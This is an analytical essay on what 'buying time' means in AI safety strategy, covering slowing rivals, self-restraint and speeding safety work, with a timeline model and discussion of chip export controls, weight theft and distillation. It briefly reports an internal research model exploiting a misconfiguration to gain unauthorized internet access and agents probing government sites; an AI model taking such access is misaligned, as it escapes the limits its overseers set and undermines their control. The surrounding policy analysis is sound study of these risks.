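# Three meanings of buying time in AI safety strategy

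## What does "buying time" mean in AI safety?

In AI safety, "buying time" means gaining time to make advanced AI systems safe before anyone builds one that could cause a catastrophe. People use the phrase for export controls, pauses in training, treaties and research programs. These measures affect different developers, and some don't slow anyone down.

The developers are a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that do frontier work, meaning they build AI systems more capable than any that exist. They advance partly by using more computing power and partly through algorithmic progress, or better methods that achieve the same capability with less computing power. Alignment is the work of getting such a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that a system should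 stay responsive to human oversight, and lists deception and unauthorized access among the failures that become more serious as models become more capable.

Some researchers think alignment needs more time than the present pace allows. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity, and that they fail if they run short at any stage. AI labor (research, engineering and analysis that AI systems do instead of people) could speed this work up a great deal, but the amount of time the AI systems have would still matter. Some of the research may also be serial, meaning each step depends on the one before, so extra staff could not fully make up for a lack of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks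 alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the current trajectory does not provide it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Others dispute the need to buy time. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough to continue without slowing down, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. President Trump considers fears about AI overblown.

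Much of the disagreement is about how capable an AI system must be before it could cause a catastrophe if safety work is not ready. Companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High threshold, at which the company will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also has a Critical threshold, at which the company also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

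The readiness date is the date when people finish the safety work that the dangerous level requires. The safety margin is the time from the readiness date to the date when any developer first crosses the dangerous level. If the safety work is ready in March and the first crossing comes in September, the margin is six months. If the crossing comes in January of that year instead, the margin is minus two months. A company's lead is how much later its nearest rival reaches the same capability, so a company can have a comfortable lead even when the safety margin is negative.

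### Three meanings

"Buying time" can mean three things, depending on whose speed a measure changes. This is an analyst's classification, and no camp in the debate holds it as a doctrine.

**Slowing rivals** means making other developers reach a given capability later than they otherwise would. Usually a government does this, though a company can too by keeping its methods secret. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced AI chips that the exporter knows will go into data centers supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), gave national security as its purpose and did not mention time for safety research. The idea that the rule buys such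 time comes from people in the AI debate. The rule doesn't change the leading American developer's speed, so if that developer was going to cross the dangerous level first, it still does so on the same day, but with a longer lead. Someone then has to use that lead for safety work. The restriction also has to slow rivals in practice, and a rival with good enough algorithmic progress can make up for some of the missing chips.

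**Slowing oneself** means that a developer or a country delays its own frontier work. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that an internal research model had exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that the company tightened its security before resuming on October 1. Such a delay makes people safer only if safety work continues during it. If a company pauses its alignment research too, it delays safety progress along with dangerous capabilities and gains nothing. The delay also helps only if no rival crosses the dangerous level in the meantime, which the company can't control.

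That second condition explains why leads come up so often in arguments about pauses. A developer that is ahead can burn its lead by slowing down to work on safety until its rival has nearly caught up. Carlsmith contrasts this with dropping out of the race, where a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. It might drop out because it refuses to be the one to risk destroying humanity, whatever others do, or because it hopes to make the race somewhat less intense. It can keep publishing safety research afterward, but the developers still racing continue to pose the risk.

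**Speeding safety** means making safety research and defenses advance faster relative to capabilities. Alignment researchers and funders can do this, as can a developer deciding who gets a model first. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to select partners before anyone else. If those partners are cyber defenders, who maintain and protect software, they can look for flaws and fix them before attackers have an equally strong tool. This delays the model's general release but not its training. It makes people safer only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found and users install the fixes.

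The word "relative" matters in this definition because a method that speeds up both alignment and capabilities research by half may bring the readiness date forward, but it brings the dangerous level forward too. Any slowdown that leaves safety work running also improves safety's pace relative to capabilities, so a loose reading of the third meaning would include the other two. It is more useful to reserve the third meaning for measures that act directly on safety work or defenses.

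In a joint pause, a developer or state slows down along with its rivals, by agreement or under a common rule.

### How people use the phrase

An influential early use of the term comes from a 2022 post in which Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged more alignment researchers to do "buying time" work. They defined it as work that leads to longer timelines and more cautious labs, so the term covered very different activities. Their examples differ in whose speed they change.

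| Activity in the 2022 post | How it should gain time | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Labs publish fewer capability advances | Each advance stays with the lab that found it | Slowing rivals; slows the whole field if every lab does it |
| New companies find it harder to enter the field | Less cautious developers arrive later | Slowing rivals |
| An evaluation reveals misaligned behavior in a lab's model | The lab delays, and may warn the others | Slowing oneself, possibly a joint pause |
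| Conferences and outreach make lab leaders more worried | Labs scale up less and agree not to race | Slowing oneself or a joint pause |

Speeding safety is missing from the table because Larsen and colleagues treated technical alignment research as an alternative to buying time. When labs move staff from capabilities to alignment, they count the extra research as a side benefit. Someone who describes early access for defenders as buying time is therefore using the phrase in a sense that its best-known advocates in 2022 had excluded.

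They did draw one lasting distinction within their own category. Some measures add "end time", which is time gained shortly before the dangerous level, when models are most useful for safety work. For example, an evaluation that stops a lab just before it deploys a very powerful system adds end time. A general slowdown that makes AI arrive a year later also gives researchers a year, but without the help of near-final models or a clear view of how the final systems will work.

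They also acknowledged that slowing only the leading lab does nothing to reduce racing between labs, and that it helps when the safety-conscious labs have a sizable advantage. In 2022 they guessed that a small group around OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic led less careful competitors by more than six months. They thought that if scale alone decided the race, slowing the most cautious labs in the group would probably do net harm. So the same post uses "buying time" both for measures they called robustly good and for one they feared could backfire, and the difference depends on who slows down.

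By 2026 the phrase was also used in plans for a leading company whose AI systems can already do much of its research. In these plans, buying time means assigning AI labor to tasks that might produce a longer delay. The systems might develop technology for checking whether a rival is keeping to a treaty, demonstrate risks so that governments become more willing to support a slowdown, or research weapons to extend a country's lead. Better treaty verification supports a joint pause, while the weapons, if they work at all, extend a lead by holding rivals back. The plans usually put alignment research by AI systems under a separate heading, since it speeds up safety work instead.

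80,000 Hours uses the phrase for something much larger, Kokotajlo's "Plan A". Under this plan, the United States and China would make a verified deal to develop AI more slowly and transparently for roughly a decade, "buying time" to solve alignment, distribute the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Both the leader and its rival slow down, and the extra time is meant for politics as much as for research.

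Political debate conflates these senses in a different way. In September 2026, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both calling for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His reason was that the United States leads China by a lot and intends to keep that lead. Advocates of burning a lead draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because they think the lead gives the United States room to slow down.

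### Other ways of dividing the subject

The most developed published alternative is Carlsmith's. It defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far, and its safety range as the most powerful systems the developer could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the range, and three "security factors" help. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks the range and the frontier, and forecasts where the next step in development will fall. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when that step would fall outside the range.

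Speeding safety closely matches Carlsmith's category of safety progress, which includes hardening the world against attack and so covers early access for defenders. The other two meanings both fall under capability restraint. Carlsmith divides restraint into an individual kind, such as burning a lead, and a collective kind, in which several actors slow down because of their dealings with each other or with an outside authority. Export controls on chips fit this division poorly. Carlsmith does mention them as a way for some nations to enforce norms on others, but the American controls slow another country's companies while American companies go ahead at full speed. That is neither self-restraint nor a shared slowdown, and it is where people most easily mistake a longer lead for a safer world. The main contribution of the three-way division is to put this case in its own category.

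The drawback of this three-way division is that it leaves out risk evaluation, one of Carlsmith's three factors. A test for dangerous capabilities doesn't change anyone's speed until someone acts on the result, but a developer without such tests cannot know when to slow down or whether a pause has lasted long enough. Any plan for buying time therefore depends on risk evaluation, whichever meaning the planner has in mind.

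*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes plans by how much time they leave for safety work. The plans run from A to E in order of decreasing political will, and the available time shrinks with it. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C a leading company can use only its own lead of two to nine months. The three-way division does not account for the amount of time, but a ten-year treaty and a two-month pause are different undertakings even if both involve a developer holding back.

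Slowing AI also has effects other than delay. It can change how many developers are near the frontier and whether the more careful ones are still among them. It gives people longer to misuse existing systems. If a limit on computing power ends suddenly, developers may rush to scale up, and progress may then be more abrupt than it would have been without the limit.

The readiness date is also a simplification, because it treats safety work as something the world either has or lacks on a given day. In Carlsmith's model, each developer has its own safety range. A method that one company has perfected does not protect anyone if another company crosses the dangerous level first without adopting it, whether because the method is secret or costs too much to use.

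## How do the three meanings differ on a timeline?

A model with two developers and three dates is enough to show the difference. It is an illustration made for this text, with invented dates that forecast nothing. Developer A reaches the dangerous level in month *a*, its rival B reaches it in month *b*, and safety work is ready in month *r*. Assume that whoever crosses first uses the safety work if it is ready, and that the later developer does too. Only the earlier crossing then matters, so

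safety margin = min(*a*, *b*) − *r*

where min(*a*, *b*) is the earlier of the two crossing months.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) develop a more elaborate model of this kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one is above the threshold, regardless of which firm that is, just as the formula above takes the earlier of A's and B's dates.

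*“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three reasons for wanting a technology to arrive later: people may want protective work to come first, progress to come in small steps, or more years for norms and institutions to develop. The formula covers only the first reason, because the margin measures the order of events. If safety work and frontier work both started five years later and then went at their usual speeds, every date would move by the same amount and the margin would not change.

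### A worked example

Suppose A crosses the dangerous level in month 24, B crosses it in month 30, and safety work is ready in month 36. A leads by six months, and the safety margin is 24 − 36 = −12 months. The table shows how different measures affect that margin.

| Measure | A crosses (*a*) | B crosses (*b*) | Safety ready (*r*) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 36 | −12 |
| Slow B by 12 months | 24 | 42 | 36 | −12 |
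| Slow A by 12 months | 36 | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| Slow both by 12 months | 36 | 42 | 36 | 0 |
| Make safety work 1.5 times as fast | 24 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Make safety work 1.2 times as fast and slow A by 6 months | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Slowing B triples A's lead, from six months to 18, but A still crosses in month 24 and the margin is unchanged.

Slowing A by 12 months gains only six, because B crosses in month 30, while A is still slowed. Slowing both by 12 months gains the full 12. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had this case in mind when they signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to "the option to buy time" and to the competitive pressure on each company and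 country "not to unilaterally slow".

The scenario in the last row of the table requires no cooperation from B. A slows by exactly its lead, and modestly faster safety work makes up the rest.

### When does each measure add to the margin?

**Slowing oneself** adds a month to the margin for each month that the developer who would cross first delays, up to the date its rival would cross. In the example, A can add at most six months this way. B would add nothing by slowing down alone, because A would still cross first.

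**Slowing rivals** adds to the margin when a rival would cross first. If B were due to cross in month 18 instead of month 30, the margin would be −18, and delaying B by 12 months would raise it to −12. Half of that delay adds nothing to the margin, because A crosses in month 24. When A is ahead, delaying B only raises the limit on how long A can usefully wait. If B were delayed to month 42, A could slow down by up to 18 months before B overtook it. A needs only 12 of those months to bring the margin to zero, but the margin doesn't improve unless A actually slows down.

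That also means the joint slowdown in the table is longer than necessary for B. Delaying A by 12 months and B by 6 months would bring both crossings to month 36.

**Speeding safety** adds to the margin no matter who is ahead. If safety work goes *s* times as fast from the start, it is ready in month *r*/*s*. To be ready by month 24, it has to go 36/24 = 1.5 times as fast. If A uses up its lead by slowing to month 30, the required speed falls to 36/30 = 1.2 times.

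Speeding up research helps less if it starts late. If the faster pace begins only in month 12, researchers still have 24 months of work left at the old speed. At 1.5 times that speed, the work takes 16 months, so they are ready in month 28 and the margin is −4. In this model, a 12-month joint delay has its full effect as long as it begins before A crosses.

By the same formula, speeding up all the safety work by about 3% brings the readiness date forward from month 36 to month 35, which improves the margin as much as delaying the first crossing by a month. Larsen and colleagues made a similar comparison when they argued for buying time. They wrote that a year's delay gives a year to the whole field, including its best researchers, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. But the comparison applies only to delays that move the first crossing. If A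 is ahead and does not slow down, someone who spends a year helping to slow B gives those researchers no extra time.

### Why is speeding safety relative?

Suppose a new tool makes both safety and capabilities research 1.5 times as fast. A now crosses in month 16 and B in month 20, and safety work is ready in month 24. The margin has improved from −12 to −8, which looks like a gain of four months.

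The tool shortens the shortfall from 12 months to 8 only because researchers work faster. The same amount of safety work is still unfinished when A crosses. With the tool, researchers have done 16 of 24 months of work by then, and without it they would have done 24 of 36, which is two-thirds in both cases. If everything instead ran at half the original speed, A would cross in month 48 and safety work would be ready in month 72. The shortfall would double from 12 months to 24, but researchers would still have done two-thirds of the work when A crossed.

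When a measure changes the speed of research, the margin in months can mislead, so it also helps to look at the share of safety work done by the first crossing. A tool raises that share only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities work. If it made safety work 1.5 times as fast and capabilities work 1.2 times as fast, A would cross in month 20 with five-sixths of the safety work done. For safety work to finish by the first crossing without delaying anyone, its speed multiplier in this example would have to be 1.5 times that of capabilities work.

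In June 2026, Anthropic described the aim in relative terms, saying that an option to slow or pause would let societal structures and alignment research "keep up with the advance of the technology" (quoted in Scientific American). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the same idea in 2002 as "differential technological development", in which people hold back dangerous technologies and advance the ones that reduce danger. *Differential technology development* (2022) likewise recommends changing the relative timing of innovations, so that defensive, safety or substitute technologies arrive earlier and risky ones later.

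In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) recounts that Bostrom considered developments that advance offense and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them. Bostrom counted such an advance as a benefit to the extent that it extends that country's technological superiority over potential enemies. On the timeline, that benefit is a longer lead, with no change in the safety margin. Nielsen questions whether projects can be sorted into offense and defense at all. A missile shield seems defensive, but it could make its owner more willing to strike first. AI research raises the same problem, because a planner has to guess how much a project will speed up each side before knowing whether it helps.

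Some protective work doesn't speed up when research does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that many risks need social responses, such as legislation and agreements between governments, which take time however good the technology is. Suppose the 36 months in the example were the time it takes to pass a law and start enforcing it. The tool that made all research 1.5 times as fast would bring A's crossing forward to month 16 but leave the law in month 36, so the margin would fall to −20 months. Anyone who expects safety to depend mainly on institutions therefore has more reason to want delay and less reason to expect faster research to help much.

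### What if the rival will not use the safety work?

The results so far depend on B adopting the safety work. If B does not, for instance because it wants a system that will help with an attack, people outside B need to have defenses ready before month *b* against whatever it builds.

If these outside defenses are also ready in month 36, the margin against B is now *b* − *r*, or 30 − 36 = −6. Slowing B by 12 months raises the margin to 6, so this measure, which had no effect in the table, now buys time directly. Slowing A by 12 months leaves the margin against B at −6. Preparing the defenses 1.2 times as fast brings the margin to zero.

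A also remains dangerous, because it still crosses in month 24, a year before the work that would make its own system safe is finished. Slowing B by 12 months solves the problem of an attack by B, with six months to spare, but does not solve A's problem. This is one reason people can disagree about export controls while agreeing on all the dates. Someone who mainly fears what a hostile developer will do with AI sees a gain of 12 months, while someone who mainly fears that the leading developer will lose control of its own system sees none.

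Misuse by terrorists or criminals has a similar structure, where B is everyone who gets a capability after the leading developer. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". In that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by improving the security of critical infrastructure or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner suggests that developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, or forecasters can lengthen it by identifying the capability sooner.

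Forecasting matters here because defenders may otherwise not know what to prepare for until A crosses. If they learn this only when A crosses in month 24, they have six months before B does. If A slows down by six months and B does not, they lose all six months, unless they can foresee the danger without A's model. Toner applies the buffer argument only to misuse, and is much less hopeful that adapting along the way would work against AI systems that escape human control.

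*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models two countries, one six months behind the other, with the follower building safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. Gan tests a 24-month joint pause under two assumptions about when the danger ends. If the first country to complete its development ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI for a defensive intervention, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. If each country stays dangerous until it has completed its own development, the chance is 79%. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so neither percentage is a forecast. The pause is the same length in both cases, so whether it looks like a success or a failure depends almost entirely on what happens with the follower afterward.

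### What does the model leave out?

Nobody knows the three dates in advance. Suppose safety work is equally likely to be ready in any month from 12 to 60, so that 36 is still the average. If A crosses in month 24, the work has a 25% chance of being ready in time. Slowing A alone by 12 months raises the chance to 37.5%, and slowing both developers raises it to 50%. A margin of zero on the best guess therefore gives only an even chance of being ready, and a careful planner would want several months more. Slowing B also has some value because *a* and *b* are uncertain, and B may be closer to the dangerous level than outsiders think.

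The readiness date is especially hard to guess, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how this uncertainty affects a plan that limits both monthly risk and total delay. In the example, safety research must cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. If a lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the lab would need at least 17.2 months. The plan allows 30 months for development, including a 12-month delay. But if research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the same protection takes more than 34 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, and the plan fails.

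Assuming a single dangerous level is also a simplification. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster can grow as the frontier moves further above the safety threshold, so crossing slightly too early can be less dangerous than crossing far too early. Systems already above the threshold also stay risky during a pause. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, and unless safety research makes enough progress in that time, the added danger from using risky models for longer can outweigh the benefit of slowing down.

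The example also changes one date at a time, but real dates affect each other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower learns from the leader, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six if the leader stops. Slowing A would therefore delay B too. It could also push back the readiness date if researchers need A's better models to finish the safety work.

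## What does slowing rival developers achieve?

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and good methods for using them. A developer can skip much of the work by copying a model someone else has trained. People who want to slow a rival therefore try to keep it from getting chips, methods and finished models, or to convince its government that racing ahead would be too dangerous. Most of the evidence is about chips and China.

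### How do chip controls delay a rival?

With a given method, a developer that has half as many chips needs about twice as long for the same training run. It can also run fewer experiments, which slows its algorithmic progress. The United States began to use this lever on a large scale in October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

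A ban on sales to China does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the controls. Foreign subsidiaries offered another route. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, and Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies then bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries without the required licenses. The Commerce Department responded that the license requirement had been in place since 2023.

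The rule of November 19, 2026 is aimed at renting computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license when a data center supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data center or to several networked to work as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their operators later switch to serving Chinese customers. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American buyers.

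A Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected data centers, staying under the limit at each, although splitting one training run among distant sites would slow it down. Enforcement also takes time. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, but Nvidia did not put it on a "no sell" list until June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

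The United States has both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened them by agreeing to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming, as before, that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include certifying that the United States has enough of the chips.

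Congress may now write stricter controls into law. On December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also target remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
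- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Measuring the delay requires knowing when Chinese companies would have reached a given capability with free access to chips. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence consists of known workarounds, the quality of Chinese models and accounts from people in the industry.

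CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that American officials repeatedly underestimated workarounds to the export controls. The early rules did not account for developers combining many weaker chips. They also relied too much on limiting interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometers (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Even a successful workaround can delay a developer, however. Using many weaker chips may be "radically inefficient", according to CSIS, and a developer that pays more for each unit of computing power can afford less of it.

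The most striking evidence against the controls came in July 2026 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems although the company had comparatively limited computing resources, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). But ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had used servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If Kratsios is right, K3 shows how badly the controls failed to keep chips from Chinese companies, but is little evidence of what the controls would achieve if they worked. If Moonshot did use few advanced chips, better methods can replace more hardware than supporters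 of the controls assume.

Reports from November 2026 suggest that the newest measures cause delay. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to at least a year if it can no longer use chips abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure on Chinese firms from both the American government and American AI companies.

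Moonshot's figure is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it assumes a total loss of overseas access. It also concerns release dates, not capability. If each release remained as large a step as before, Moonshot would advance at half its present speed, and a capability 12 months away would take 24 months. If it put more progress into each release, the delay would be shorter. Z.AI has already tried to get more capability from a smaller model. It released GLM-5.4, which has a new design and, according to the company, matches models about three to four times its size.

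This evidence makes a delay of some months plausible for companies that depend on rented American chips. It doesn't support a precise figure for China as a whole, still less for the effect of the controls since 2022.

### How does security against theft and copying delay a rival?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. A rival that steals the weights can therefore erase a developer's lead almost immediately. If it steals only the methods, it catches up more slowly because it still has to train a model, but it doesn't have to discover the methods itself.

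Theft matters most when the leader has slowed down. In the earlier example, A was due to cross the dangerous level in month 24 and B in month 30. Suppose A slows down in month 22, when its model is two months of work short of that level, to give safety researchers more time. If B steals the model and continues developing it at A's former speed, B crosses in month 24. A's delay then gains no time, though it could have gained six months if the weights had been secure.

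Distillation is a less direct way of copying, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It works only on models that the copier can query, whereas a thief might take one that its developer has never released. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had allegedly built an internal platform for distillation that switched between ways of accessing the models to avoid detection.

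American companies can respond by detecting and blocking such use. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. This is a single anonymous account, but it is direct evidence that a company can slow a rival without a new law. Distillation alone is unlikely to let the copier overtake the original, so these safeguards mostly lengthen the leader's lead. They change the date of the first crossing only if the copier would otherwise have overtaken the leader.

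The US government briefly had an export control for weights as well. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the January 2025 rule, which covered the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them. The November 2026 rule formally removed the classification for those weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Weight security now depends mainly on what companies do themselves.

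### Entente and deterrence

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly while delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei mainly wanted democracies to set the terms of a world with powerful AI. Carlsmith treats the plan as a possible route to restraint, because the same incentives and pressure could bring other nations into a global regime for governing AI development.

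The entente slows the rival and speeds up the leader. This makes the first crossing safer only if the coalition later uses some of its lead for safety work or uses its power to get everyone to slow down.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from bidding for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage a project that threatened them. If this worked, it would restrain whichever country was ahead. Each government would see it as a way to slow its rivals, but together they would delay the first crossing, which chip controls on a follower cannot do.

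Carlsmith suspects that such an arrangement would be dangerously unstable, because it depends on countries being unable to develop effective defenses. A country that learned to protect its project could race ahead without fear. Its rivals might feel pressure to act before the defenses were ready, so the arrangement could break down just as AI was becoming most dangerous. Carlsmith still thinks deterrence may have a role, partly because it could grow out of existing rivalries without a central authority.

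The proposals also conflict, because a coalition seeking military superiority through AI is making the kind of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect other states to prevent. Both proposals risk war, and Carlsmith warns that a war between great powers could itself threaten humanity's future, especially once AI has made weapons more destructive.

### The case for slowing rivals

Supporters can point out that nobody knows for certain who will cross first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B is much further along than outsiders think and will cross in month 18, and an 80% chance that it will cross in month 30. A still crosses in month 24. Delaying B by 12 months postpones the first crossing by six months in the first case and not at all in the second, an average gain of 1.2 months. The average gain is small, but it comes from the case where safety work is least ready. It matters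 more if B is also careless, because B might ignore safety methods that A would have used.

Critics reply that export controls sort developers by nationality, which is a poor guide to how careful they are. The American companies that gain from the controls have also had safety failures, including the unauthorized internet access that led OpenAI to halt training in September 2026. The controls also don't slow one American company relative to another. If Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, delaying Moonshot leaves Anthropic's lead unchanged. Anyone who defends the controls on the grounds that rivals are careless therefore needs evidence about particular developers. The case for the controls is strongest for someone who mainly fears what a hostile government would do with the technology, because nationality then matters directly.

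Better security is easier to justify because it preserves the option to slow down later. A company that cannot protect its weights cannot count on having a lead that would let it slow down, even if it wants to. Security also protects against theft by anyone, including criminals and careless domestic developers.

Secrecy has limits as a way to slow rivals, because they can discover the same methods independently and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. Strict secrecy can also keep safety methods from the developers who need them. A company can reduce this problem by publishing its safety research while protecting its weights and training methods, but some training methods also improve safety, and the company would have to choose whether to share those.

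### The case against

Export controls give the target country a reason to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favored the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology faster. SMIC had already made a 7-nanometer chip, which was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. If Chinese factories eventually produce enough good chips, Washington will have lost its leverage and strengthened a competitor.

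Supporters of the controls reply that China has strategic reasons to build its own chip industry anyway, so selling it American chips might not slow that effort much. They also argue that replacing American chips takes time, especially if allied countries also withhold chipmaking machines, as the MATCH Act intends. How much China's substitutes matter depends on when AI reaches the dangerous level. If that is two years away and Chinese chips need five years to catch up, the substitutes will come too late to undo the delay, but if it is fifteen years away, the controls may have little effect by then.

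The damage to US-China relations may be more serious. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the chip measures pending in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ABC News reports that Trump has acknowledged the tension too, suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

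In an illustration from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If controls guarantee that your country comes first but remove any chance of both sides slowing down, the risk is 50%. Without controls, a 20% chance of mutual restraint would give the same 50% risk, even if the rival were certain to win any race. With any higher chance of restraint, the controls would increase the risk. The example shows that a small loss in the prospects for agreement can cancel the benefit of finishing first. Carlsmith chose the percentages only to show the structure of the problem, and the comparison ignores which country people would prefer to win.

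But controls may not destroy those prospects, and could improve them. A country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from calling it off, and the United States could offer access to chips in return. Carlsmith considers the concentrated chip supply chain an important source of leverage for any effort at restraint. The controls also have not ended contact between the leaders. Washington released the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. However, an agreement to slow down would require a lot of trust, and continued meetings are weak evidence of it.

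Slowing the follower may also speed up the leader, because chips that Chinese companies cannot rent become available to others. In late November, The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though other causes may have contributed. If cheaper computing power made A 5% faster from the start of the earlier example, A would cross in just under 23 months instead of 24, so a measure meant to buy time would have lost about a month.

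Supporters can answer that American developers already compete with each other for chips and would buy as many as they could anyway, so the extra supply may change little. A longer lead over China could also weaken one of the main arguments against slowing down at home. But that depends on whether the leader is willing to give up some of its lead, and under the entente the leading coalition is supposed to build quickly while holding others back.

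## What does a developer gain by slowing its own work?

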